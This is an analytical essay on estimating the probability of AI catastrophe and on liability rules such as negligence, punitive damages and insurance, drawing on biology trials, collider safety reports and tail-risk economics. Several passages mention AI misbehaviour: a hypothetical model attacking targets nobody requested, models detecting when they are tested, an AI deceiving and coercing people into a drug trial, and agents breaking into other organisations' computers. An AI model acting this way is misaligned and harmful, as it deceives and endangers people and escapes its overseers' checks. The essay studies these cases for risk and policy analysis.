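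A criminal's decision to misuse a model does not automatically break the chain of causation. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a defendant remains liable if the likelihood of such a crime was what made its conduct careless. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators also remain liable for harm done by third parties if they fail to provide adequate security. But judges sometimes rule that a seller had no duty to guard against its customers' misconduct. Car dealers, for example, do not have to check that buyers have valid licences. An AI company that has warned of terrorist misuse may do better to argue that it had no such duty than to argue that the crime was unforeseeable.

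## How to act on a probability that cannot be measured well

A jury weighing precautions against danger, a regulator enforcing a risk threshold, and a developer arguing that its release adds little to existing dangers all need some idea of the likelihood of harm. Nobody can look up this probability, but researchers can measure some of the things it depends on. A biology trial published in 2026 shows how much we can learn from such measurements.

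### What an experiment can measure

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned them to two groups, one with internet access but no AI and one that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

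AI made no visible difference to how many people finished, but so few did that the trial could easily have missed an effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. They pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have cut that chance by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

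Turning this result into a probability of catastrophe requires assumptions about how often attacks are attempted and how often they succeed without AI. The earlier discussion of risk thresholds used invented figures of a 5% chance each year that some group seriously attempts a biological attack, and a 1% chance that the attempt succeeds without AI. If AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42, it adds 5% × 0.42%, or about 1 in 4,800, to the yearly risk. At the top of the interval it adds about 1 in 1,200, and at the bottom it lowers the risk. A limit of 1 in 10,000 falls inside that range, so even the largest trial of its kind cannot show which side of the limit the models were on.

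Even this calculation assumes that terrorists resemble the trial's paid volunteers, most of whom were undergraduates. It also assumes that help with laboratory tasks carries over to the whole plot, although the trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. Finally, it assumes that AI does not lead more groups to try, and that later models are no better than those of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

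A test of what a model does on its own initiative would leave a similar gap. Suppose testers switch off a model's safeguards and give it ordinary tasks in a simulated computer network, and in 30% of runs it attacks a target nobody asked it to attack.

The 30% is how often the model attempted an attack when the test gave it the opportunity, not the chance that a release causes one. Suppose customers give the released model a million long tasks a year, and 1 in 10,000 of them offers a similar opportunity. The model would then attempt about 30 attacks. If safeguards miss 1% of these and 1 in 1,000 of the missed attacks becomes a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 1 in 3,300. Of the five numbers in that calculation, only the 30% comes from the test. If the 1 in 10,000, the 1% and the 1 in 1,000 could each be ten times too high or too low, the yearly risk could be anywhere from about 1 in 3.3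 million to about 1 in 4.

Developers can still learn from such experiments. Hong and colleagues found it unlikely that mid-2025 models made ordinary novices ten times as capable. If a new model attacked unrequested targets far more often than its predecessor did in the same simulation, the developer would have a reason to treat it more cautiously. But people with the same measurements can reasonably disagree by a factor of thousands about the probability of a catastrophe.

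### Averaging over rival models

Suppose a developer's staff have two accounts of how dangerous their release is. On the first, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in a million. On the second, it is 1 in 100. They are 90% confident in the first account and 10% confident in the second. (Philosophers call such a degree of confidence a credence.) The overall probability is the average of the two, weighted by credence:

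0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0010009

The combined probability of catastrophe is about 1 in 1,000, and 99.9% of it comes from the account the staff think is probably wrong. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected harm is about $1 billion. A manager who used only the likelier account would estimate the expected harm at $1 million and refuse to buy a $100 million safeguard that was well worth its price.

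The arithmetic also shows where more research would help. If the staff spent a year proving that the probability under the first account is 1 in a billion, the average would hardly change. Evidence that lowered their credence in the second, pessimistic account from 10% to 1% would reduce the average to about 1 in 10,000. Safe releases would lower that credence only slowly. Someone who started at 10% should still be at about 7.6% after thirty releases without a disaster.

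The method's weakness is that the credences are themselves guesses. The result also depends on how the two figures are combined. If they came from different experts, an organiser might take a geometric average, which multiplies the estimates instead of adding them. With the same weights, that gives about 1 in 400,000. The ordinary average is right for a single person who is unsure which account is true, because it follows from the rules of probability. A committee has no equally clear reason to prefer it, and a company that wanted a low number could choose the geometric average.

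### The chance that the argument is wrong

The pessimistic account in that example was at least an account. Often a developer has one argument that its model is safe, and the alternative is that the argument contains a mistake nobody has found. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a way to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument's being sound. Then

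P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given that". A safety report can supply only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its own reasoning is right.

Suppose a report gives a 1 in a billion risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The overall probability is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

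The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a study that estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physicists have made such mistakes when the stakes were high. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers at Los Alamos predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The explosion was 15 megatons because they had left one reaction out of their model.

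The adjustment matters only for very small estimates. If a developer puts the risk at 1 in 100, the possibility of error could raise or lower the estimate. But if its safety case puts the risk at 1 in a million, a 5% chance of a flaw in the case, combined with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe given a flaw, would raise the estimate to about 1 in 20,000. For an AI model, 5% seems low, since safety testing is a new field and the model may be able to detect when it is being tested.

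The probability of a catastrophe if the argument fails is much harder to estimate. A bad proof of safety is not evidence of danger, and most releases would be harmless even if nobody had written a safety case, so the formula cannot produce a trustworthy figure. It does show that a calculation that looks sound is not enough reason to believe a figure of 1 in a billion. A developer can reduce the problem by giving several independent arguments for safety, so that a catastrophe would require all of them to fail.

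### The collider safety reports

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the safety reports for two particle colliders. One was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), near New York. Critics feared that it might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same. Physicists led by Wit Busza concluded in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999) that established physical laws "firmly excluded" any such catastrophe.

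Busza's group and a second group also used the survival of the Moon and stars, which cosmic rays have been striking for billions of years, to calculate upper limits on the risk. The second group's main limit was 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this limit by the Earth's population to get up to 120 expected deaths. Kent added that this was only an upper limit and that the real risk could have been far lower or zero.

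In the first version of their paper, Busza's group described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew such reassurances and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. According to Kent, the American government had by then authorised the experiments, partly because of the first version. He wanted society to agree on acceptable limits on risk before anyone proposed an experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it.

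The second group's calculation also needed about thirty steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the calculated risk. The reasoning did have a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Even if such disasters were common in the universe, any observers would be on planets that had been lucky enough to survive, so survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected limit was even lower, below 1 in a trillion per year. The flaw had not hidden a danger, but nobody knew that during the collider's first five years.

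The reasons for thinking the Large Hadron Collider safe kept changing. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts the debate over whether the collider, run by the European laboratory CERN, could create a dangerous black hole. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could create a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate at once, but the following year a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned whether they would. A 2008 paper then offered several lines of defence, each of which mattered only if the one before it failed.

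Ord and colleagues admired the structure of that last paper but did not think it settled the question. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of destroying the Earth given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, which they said nobody had shown. Physicists might reasonably answer that most unknown physics would not produce a black hole capable of destroying the planet.

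AI developers are worse placed than these physicists because they have no established theory of what their models will do, and nothing like cosmic rays has tested similar models for billions of years. If physicists with those advantages had to keep correcting their arguments, a developer's claim of a one-in-a-billion risk deserves very little trust.

### Losses with no finite average

The calculations so far have assumed a catastrophe of a fixed size. In reality an accident might cost $1 billion, $1 trillion or much more, and the expected harm depends on how quickly the probability falls as the loss grows. Extreme values are vanishingly rare in a thin-tailed distribution, such as people's heights, but more common in a fat-tailed one, such as changes in share prices. Phillips-Robins notes that the largest monthly rise in American shares between 1871 and 2021 was about 50%, whereas the expected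 record under a bell curve with the same average and spread would be about 16%. Pandemics and wars also have fat tails.

Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing more than $1 billion in damage, and that larger losses follow a Pareto distribution, the standard example of a fat tail:

probability of a loss above x = (1/1,000) × ($1 billion ÷ x)^k

The number k measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. The table shows how the expected harm changes with the largest loss the analyst counts, for three values of k.

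| k | Chance of exceeding a loss ten times as large | Losses up to $1 trillion | Losses up to $1,000 trillion | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times smaller | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 1 | 10 times smaller | $6.9 million | $13.8 million | infinite |
| 0.5 | about 3 times smaller | $31 million | $999 million | infinite |

When k is 1, losses between $1 billion and $10 billion contribute $2.3 million to the expected harm. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion are ten times rarer but ten times larger, so they contribute another $2.3 million. Each further tenfold band adds the same amount, so the expected harm grows without limit. When k is 0.5, each band contributes more than the last, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the largest loss the analyst includes. No one has the data to say which row describes AI, or whether AI losses follow this pattern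 at all.

The supply of money is finite, so an actual loss in dollars cannot be infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman reached an infinite figure by measuring welfare instead. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that we can learn little from experience about events far outside it. Suppose warming follows a bell curve of unknown width. A careful analyst would average over all the possible widths, which gives a distribution with a fatter tail than any one bell curve. From 22 climate studies, Weitzman estimated roughly a 5% chance that the world would eventually warm by more than 10°C and a 1% chance that it would warm by more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain".

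He combined this with a common assumption in economics, that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer a person is. If the harm from losing a dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the tail is fat enough, the expected loss of welfare is infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits then gives no useful guidance, because it seems to imply that society should give up nearly everything it has to reduce the danger.

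A simplified version by another economist, William Nordhaus, shows when this happens. Let c be consumption, and suppose that welfare is proportional to −1/c^(α − 1), so a larger α means a greater horror of poverty. Suppose also that the probability density near zero consumption is proportional to c^m, so a smaller m means a fatter tail. Expected welfare is finite only if

m + 2 > α

The sum is finite with α = 2.5 and m = 1.5, but it is minus infinity with α = 3.5 and m = 1. A fat tail alone is therefore not enough for the theorem to apply, and whether it applies can depend on modest changes in α and m, neither of which anyone can observe.

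In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) mainly criticizes Weitzman's assumption about welfare. Under that assumption, humanity should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. But people accept small risks of death for ordinary benefits, so they treat death as very bad but not infinitely bad. Nordhaus also looked at past collapses in consumption and found that their tail was not fat enough for the dismal theorem to apply. He had already concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions fail in a wide range of cases.

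The criticism removes the infinite expected loss, but the practical problem remains. Weitzman himself proposed a finite value for the survival of civilisation, and accepted that the answer would then depend heavily on the value chosen. Weitzman (2011) later said that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particulars. For an AI release, it is useful to ask how much of the expected harm comes from losses larger than any on record, because an analyst who stops counting at $1 trillion may leave out most of it.

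### When tiny chances decide everything

If very large losses count in full, a very small chance of one can outweigh everything else. Phillips-Robins compares a programme that will almost certainly save a few thousand lives by reducing air pollution with one that has a tiny chance of preventing human extinction. The judge and scholar Richard Posner put the minimum cost of extinction at $600 trillion. At that figure, a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing it is worth $60 billion, or 6,000 lives at $10 million each. Someone who also counts future generations might set the cost a thousand times higher, and then a 1 in 10 million chance would be worth the same amount.

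Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the problem of letting tiny probabilities of extreme outcomes dominate a decision. With little evidence, a person could block any release by describing a terrible enough disaster, or justify it by describing a wonderful enough cure.

One response is to ignore probabilities below some level. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon suggested treating anything less likely than 1 in 10,000 as impossible. American agencies sometimes do something similar, and the Supreme Court has let them treat small and uncertain risks as zero in some circumstances, according to Phillips-Robins.

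A rule that ignores risks below 1 in 10,000 would work badly for AI. If each of fifty releases has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a regulator that assesses them one by one ignores them all, though together they carry a risk of about 1 in 400. A company could also divide one danger into many by listing each pathogen and each target separately, until every item fell below the cutoff. And the rule would count a risk of 1 in 9,999 but ignore one of 1 in 10,001, though no estimate in this field is precise enough to distinguish them.

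Phillips-Robins gives a more general argument against refusing long shots. A 99.999% chance of saving a million people is clearly better than saving one person for certain. A very slightly lower chance of saving ten times as many seems better still. After a million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is only about 1 in 22,000. Anyone who rejects that last gamble has to say at which step a tenfold gain stopped being worth a small loss of probability.

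That argument shows that every position here has a drawback, but a regulator does not have to act on every wild claim. Phillips-Robins replies that a claim to save billions of lives should arouse more suspicion than a claim to save ten. On some ways of updating beliefs, suspicion grows so quickly that the expected value falls as the promised benefit rises. Ord and colleagues similarly point out that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. But there is no plausible mechanism, and not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out.

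A model that helps people make pathogens has a plausible mechanism for causing mass death. Many estimates of the risk from AI are closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in a trillion, and ordinary safety rules routinely deal with risks of that size. Fanaticism is a poor objection to someone who thinks the probability is not negligible, though it is a good one to someone who relies on a vast harm to make up for a negligible probability.

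### Working with a range

Some theorists would use a range of probabilities instead of a single number, an approach known as imprecise probability. Someone who thinks the evidence supports anything between 0.1% and 10% can state that range and apply a decision rule to it. The approach can be illustrated with the earlier example, in which a developer chooses between releasing a model now, releasing it in stages and delaying for a year. The expected values are in billions of dollars.

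| Option | If the chance of danger is 0.1% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 98.9 | −10 |
| Staged release | 79.9 | 69 |
| Delay a year | 50.0 | 45 |

A permissive rule allows any option that is best at some probability in the range. Under this rule, the developer may release the model at once or in stages, but it should not delay, because staged release beats delay at every probability in the range. Under a cautious rule, the developer chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest, which is staged release. The developer could also take a weighted average of the two columns. It would then prefer releasing at once only if it put more than about 81% of the weight on the optimistic column.

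Using a range of probabilities is more honest than inventing a figure, and here it narrows the choice considerably. But the developer still has to justify the ends of the range. If the range includes every probability from 0% to 100%, the cautious rule becomes maximin and leads to delay. Each rule also reflects an attitude to risk that the evidence cannot determine.

Phillips-Robins argues that officials cannot avoid probabilities. He uses the Dutch book argument, in which a person whose betting odds break the rules of probability accepts a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Critics reply that people can refuse strange bets, and he answers that officials cannot refuse to choose a policy. But an official who has only a range of probabilities still chooses a policy, and the choice of staged release above is consistent with many different probabilities.

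A developer using a range would have to write down the highest and lowest estimates it considered credible and explain why it excluded the others. A court would have a harder job, because the Hand formula uses only one probability. If the missing safeguard was worth its cost at the top of the range but not at the bottom, the verdict depends on which end the jury uses. The easiest cases are those in which the safeguard was worth its cost even at the bottom of the range, because the plaintiff can win without settling the argument about probability.

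### Making experts' guesses easier to check

Developers and regulators will still have to ask people to estimate probabilities that no experiment supplies. In structured expert judgment, each expert first gives a best guess and a range without consulting the others. The experts then compare their reasons and revise their answers, and an organiser combines them by a rule fixed in advance. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a version in which the experts also answer test questions with known answers, and the estimates of those who do well get more weight.

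The biology trial shows why test questions are useful. Before the results came in, subject experts and forecasters with strong records predicted that AI would more than double the share of novices who completed the core sequence, from 12% to 27%. The actual figures were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. One trial is a small sample, but it is a reason to be cautious about relying on those experts' opinions. Even someone who predicts laboratory work well may know nothing about how many terrorists there are, and nobody can yet score a forecast of an AI catastrophe.

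A developer using this method would need outsiders on the panel and a published record of their disagreements. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), an earlier paper by Kent, recommends that one side argue for safety and the other play devil's advocate. Ordinary scientific habits are not enough, because researchers usually dismiss an idea with a 1% chance of being right, and a 1% chance of destroying the world is far too large to dismiss.

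American federal judges already screen expert testimony for reliability, and may ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it goes wrong. A panel would have trouble answering those questions about its estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but would find them easier to answer about its estimates of smaller steps toward it, such as how often attackers get past a filter.

Judges may also struggle to find disinterested experts. CERN has said that half of the world's particle physicists come there for their research, and all five members of the group that reviewed the collider's safety worked in its theory division. Johnson suggests that judges instead consider things a non-physicist can assess, such as whether the people who vouched for safety had careers at stake, how long their argument is, and how many of its assumptions are matters of judgement. Bias can affect a thirty-step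 argument far more easily than a sum like 2 + 2. These criteria would suit AI, where the people who best understand a model usually work for its developer. They help a judge decide how much to trust an estimate, but not what to use instead.

### Choices that hold up across scenarios

A developer can also put off estimating the probability and first ask where its plan would fail. In this approach, called robust choice, the developer looks for a plan that gives acceptable results in many scenarios instead of the best result in one. Suppose the developer wants a plan that brings at least $60 billion in benefits if the model is harmless and causes no more than $50 billion in damage if it is dangerous. Of the three options above, only staged release meets both requirements, with a gain of $80 billion and a loss of $30 billion.

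The developer then looks for ways the plan could fail. Staged release depends on the first users noticing the danger in time. It fails if one of them steals the weights, or if the model causes harm within hours. The developer might respond by limiting the first stage to vetted customers and withholding the most dangerous abilities. It repeats the process until the remaining failures seem too far-fetched or too expensive to prevent.

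Judgements of probability return at that last stage, since calling something "far-fetched" is one. Somebody also has to choose the targets of $60 billion and $50 billion, and a developer could choose targets that suit the release it already wanted. But the method needs only rough judgements, and it produces better plans along the way. It also suits courts, because a jury can understand whether a company considered theft of the weights and prepared for it, even if no witness can say how likely theft was. Juries already think about reasonable care in much the same way.

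### What an executive's estimate proves

Public estimates of the danger from AI differ widely. At an Axios conference in September 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Evan Hubinger, who works for him, put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10%. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, forecasts that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Andrew Ng has called such fears overhyped. These people are not all answering the same question, which explains part of their disagreement but by no means all of it. "Really badly" can mean something short of extinction, Hubinger's figure covers ten years, and Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about machines that may not exist yet.

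If a catastrophe led to a lawsuit, the plaintiff would want the jury to hear about Amodei's 25% estimate of AI going badly. American rules of evidence generally allow a plaintiff to use a company's own statements against it. The estimate would be some evidence of foreseeability, because courts ask only whether a defendant should have foreseen harm of the same general kind, and a chief executive who talks of disaster can hardly claim he never considered it. But the estimate does not identify a kind of harm. In a case about a pathogen, OpenAI's finding that one of its models could help novices create biological threats would be much stronger evidence, even though it includes no probability of catastrophe.

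Like Hubinger's figure, the percentage concerns AI as a whole, so it is poor evidence of how dangerous one release was. If the entire 25% came from 500 equally dangerous releases, each would carry a risk of about 1 in 1,700. If it came from systems nobody has built yet, a current release might carry almost none of it. An executive may also have reasons to exaggerate the danger, since a dangerous technology sounds powerful, or to play it down.

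Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the project that built the first atomic bomb, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere or oceans had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent examined the scientists' analysis and found neither that figure nor anything from which to derive one. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". The figure seems to show how much risk Compton was willing to take, but it is not a reliable estimate of the actual risk.

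An executive's private estimate of the risk could matter in court, even if it is badly founded. Suppose a chief executive believed that a release had a 1% chance of killing thousands of people and approved it without further tests. A jury could ask why someone who believed this did so little. Johnson suggests comparing what experts say about their own project with what they say elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall, for example, called the risk from the collider "essentially nonexistent" while warning that experts in finance were shortsighted and had conflicts of interest. A lawyer could likewise ask an AI executive to reconcile a warning to the public with an assurance to the court. The executive may have a good answer, such as that the warning was about the industry and the assurance was about one model.

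If courts treated every candid estimate of risk as an admission of fault, companies would soon give fewer of them. CERN's chief scientific officer told the *New Yorker* in 2007 that its officials had instructions to say that the probability of disaster was zero, rather than very small. AI companies could easily adopt the same policy, and the public would then know even less about what the people building AI systems believe about the risk.

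## When the harm exceeds what the developer can pay

Even if a court knew the exact probability of a disaster, it could not take more from a developer than the developer owns. Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. A company is judgment-proof if the damages a court could award exceed its assets and insurance. Some of its victims then go unpaid. The company also has less reason to be careful, because it can ignore any harm beyond what it can lose. For example, a developer that owns $5 billion would lose the same amount in a $200 billion disaster as in a $5 billion one.

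### Three safety regimes with $5 billion at stake

Ramakrishnan gives the developer in his three-regime example total assets of $5 billion. The possible disaster would still cost $200 billion, and the Hand formula still requires the comprehensive regime. The developer, however, compares the price of each regime with what it expects to lose itself:

total cost = cost of the regime + (probability of having to pay × $5 billion)

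The table gives the result in millions of dollars.

| Safety regime | Strict liability | Negligence, if courts require the advanced regime | Negligence, if courts require the comprehensive regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 205 | 200 | 200 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime. Moving up to the advanced one would cost $40 million and prevent $1 billion of expected harm, but would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $25 million.

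Under negligence, a developer that meets the standard pays nothing if the disaster happens. If courts require only the advanced regime, the developer adopts it, because spending $50 million on safety is cheaper than spending $10 million and running a 1% chance of losing everything. If courts require the comprehensive regime, the developer chooses the basic one and accepts the risk of liability. Larger awards would not change this, because the developer can lose no more than the $5 billion it has. Even with no safety programme, a 2% chance of losing that amount is an expected loss of $100 million, half the price of the comprehensive regime.

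Under negligence, the developer would need about $30 billion in assets before the comprehensive regime became its cheapest choice. At that size, the advanced regime costs it $200 million, the same as the comprehensive regime, with $50 million going to safety and $150 million in expected losses (0.5% of $30 billion). Under strict liability, the developer would need $37.5 billion, because it could still lose all its assets after adopting the comprehensive regime.

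These figures assume that the developer cares only about its average costs, has no insurance, and pays for safety without reducing the assets at risk. They also assume that it knows what courts will require, that a careless developer always loses everything it owns, and that a careful one always wins.

The example supports Ramakrishnan's claim that negligence can give better incentives than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt the developer, but only for developers of certain sizes. If courts require the comprehensive regime, negligence does better for developers worth between $30 billion and $37.5 billion. If courts require only the advanced regime, negligence does better for those worth between $4 billion and $8 billion. Above $37.5 billion, strict liability does better than a negligence rule that requires too little, because under strict liability the developer chooses the comprehensive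 regime without a court requiring it.

Real juries are less predictable, but Ramakrishnan thinks each extra precaution improves the developer's chance of persuading a jury that it was careful, and that even a modest improvement is valuable when the whole company is at stake. The $5 billion developer would adopt the advanced regime if it thought a jury would excuse it more than 60% of the time, but it would not adopt the comprehensive regime however likely it thought a jury was to excuse it.

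Ramakrishnan also imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% chance of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion with the safer release and $5 trillion with the more dangerous one, which is also more profitable. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer release, since either disaster would ruin it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might save the company, because a jury might find that it had been careful. He adds that a company's lawyers can use this argument to persuade its executives to follow good safety practices, whereas under strict liability they would have no comparable argument.

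### How much the largest developers could pay

The leading developers are now much richer than the one in the example. Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees.

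A company with $132 billion to lose would choose the comprehensive regime in the example under either rule. But the problem returns if the disaster causes $5 trillion in losses. The company's $132 billion would then cover 2.6% of the loss, about the same share as the developer with $5 billion could pay of a $200 billion loss.

Victims might not receive all of that money either. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $895.4 billion in contractual obligations, mostly for computing it had not yet received. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its suppliers might claim some of the same assets as the victims.

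The owners of such a company have more reason to be careful than its cash alone would give them, because they can also lose the value of their shares. CBS News reported that investors were expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, and a disaster could wipe that out. Less of this value would be available to compensate victims, because most of it depends on future sales that the disaster might prevent.

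### Making developers pay for disasters that have not happened

Gabriel Weil wants courts to use punitive damages in smaller cases to make developers pay for uninsurable risks before the harm happens. A risk is uninsurable when the harm would be too large for any award or insurance policy to cover. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil imagines a company that puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some fall ill. The patients can sue for their injuries, but the incident also shows that the company released a system that would deceive people to complete a task, which might have led to much worse harm.

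Weil would add punitive damages to each patient's compensation, using this formula:

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

S is the plaintiff's punitive award. N is the expected harm from the release that no court could make the developer pay for, such as human extinction. C_P is the plaintiff's compensation, and C_T is all the compensable harm that a reasonable person would have expected from the release.

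E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halved the expected injury would also halve the uninsurable risk, E_P is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10%, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average of this measure across all compensable harms. A patient deceived by the system would receive a larger punitive award than someone who suffered an equally costly injury from an ordinary software fault, because the deception is more closely linked to the uninsurable risk.

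Suppose a release creates $100 million of expected uninsurable harm and has a 1% chance of causing one linked incident with $20 million in injuries. The expected compensable harm is 1% of $20 million, or $200,000. If the incident happens, the injuries are 100 times that amount, so the punitive award is 100 times the expected uninsurable harm, or $10 billion. The developer has a 1% chance of paying this award, so its expected payment is $100 million, which equals the expected uninsurable harm.

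The result depends on C_T being the compensable harm expected at the time of release. Weil suggests at one point that estimating C_T only requires finding out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. In the example, C_T would then be $20 million, so the punitive award would be only $100 million and the developer would expect to pay $1 million.

The formula rewards the right precautions, because halving the uninsurable risk halves the award even if ordinary injuries remain just as likely. But it requires an estimate of N. Weil proposes that evaluators list the ways the system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate whether it is capable of each and how likely it would be to do it, using only what the developer knew or should have known at the time of release. A jury would then choose a figure within the range of reasonable estimates. If that range ran from $10 million to $10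 billion, as in the earlier example of deep uncertainty, the award for an incident with a 1% chance could be anything from $1 billion to $1 trillion.

### Constitutional limits on the award

American law would not currently allow the $10 billion award. To win punitive damages, a plaintiff normally has to prove malice or reckless indifference to other people's rights, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. A legislature could remove that requirement for AI, but not the constitutional limits on punitive damages.

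In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle claims against a customer who had caused a fatal road accident, and a jury awarded more than his policy covered. He and his wife sued the insurer, and the Utah Supreme Court upheld $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The US Supreme Court held that the punitive award was unconstitutional. It declined to set a fixed limit, but wrote that few awards significantly above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be acceptable. It added that when the compensation is already substantial, the limit on punitive damages may be an equal amount.

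The $10 billion award is 500 times the patients' compensation. An award of nine times their compensation would be $180 million, and the developer would expect to pay $1.8 million for a risk worth $100 million.

Weil's supporters could cite *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the compensatory damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. Courts may therefore sometimes consider harm that never happened, but in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all of the $10 billion would be for danger to people outside the lawsuit. This is probably a more serious obstacle than the ratio, because it would apply even to a modest award.

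### Disasters without a warning

Even without these limits, the scheme depends on small incidents happening often enough. The developer with $5 billion in assets could not pay the $10 billion award. The award would be $5 billion or less only if the linked incident had at least a 2% chance of happening.

The three-regime example is more demanding. Under the basic regime, there is a 1% chance of a disaster that leaves $195 billion unpaid, so the expected uninsurable harm is $1.95 billion. A developer with $5 billion could pay the full charge only if a linked incident had at least a 39% chance of happening. If the chance were lower, the developer would be judgment-proof against the punitive award too.

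Some dangers are more likely than others to produce such incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers in July 2026 without causing a catastrophe, and a court could plausibly link break-ins like these to the risk of a much larger attack. There might be no comparable warning before a model helps someone release a pathogen, because the first successful attack could be the catastrophe.

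The scheme could also encourage developers to prevent the small incidents that warn of a disaster instead of the disaster itself. Developers get no credit under Weil's formula for reducing small incidents alone, but he acknowledges that a developer that prevents every compensable incident would pay no punitive damages, however dangerous its model remains, because no plaintiff could sue.

Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, likewise warns in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that harms correlated with the uninsurable risks may be hard to find. He would prefer the government to insure developers against these risks and charge each developer according to the danger it creates. He argues that this would require fewer lawsuits and show developers more clearly which risks to reduce, provided that the government can price the risks accurately. That condition is hard to meet, because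 the government would have to estimate the same probabilities as Weil's juries. But it could use the same team of specialists for every developer and revise its charges each year, while a jury would decide once, after an accident, based on opposing estimates from each side's lawyers.

### How nuclear power dealt with the problem

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when electricity companies and their suppliers were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them. It responded with the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes three layers of protection under the present system. Ordinary insurers cover the first $500 million or so of damage from an accident, the nuclear industry together covers roughly the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the third layer.

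Reactor owners pay for the second layer only if an accident somewhere in the country exhausts the first, and then the owners of every reactor must contribute. Divided among more than ninety reactors, $13 billion is about $140 million each. The government's layer is less definite, because the law commits Congress to consider what further compensation is needed but does not promise a particular sum.

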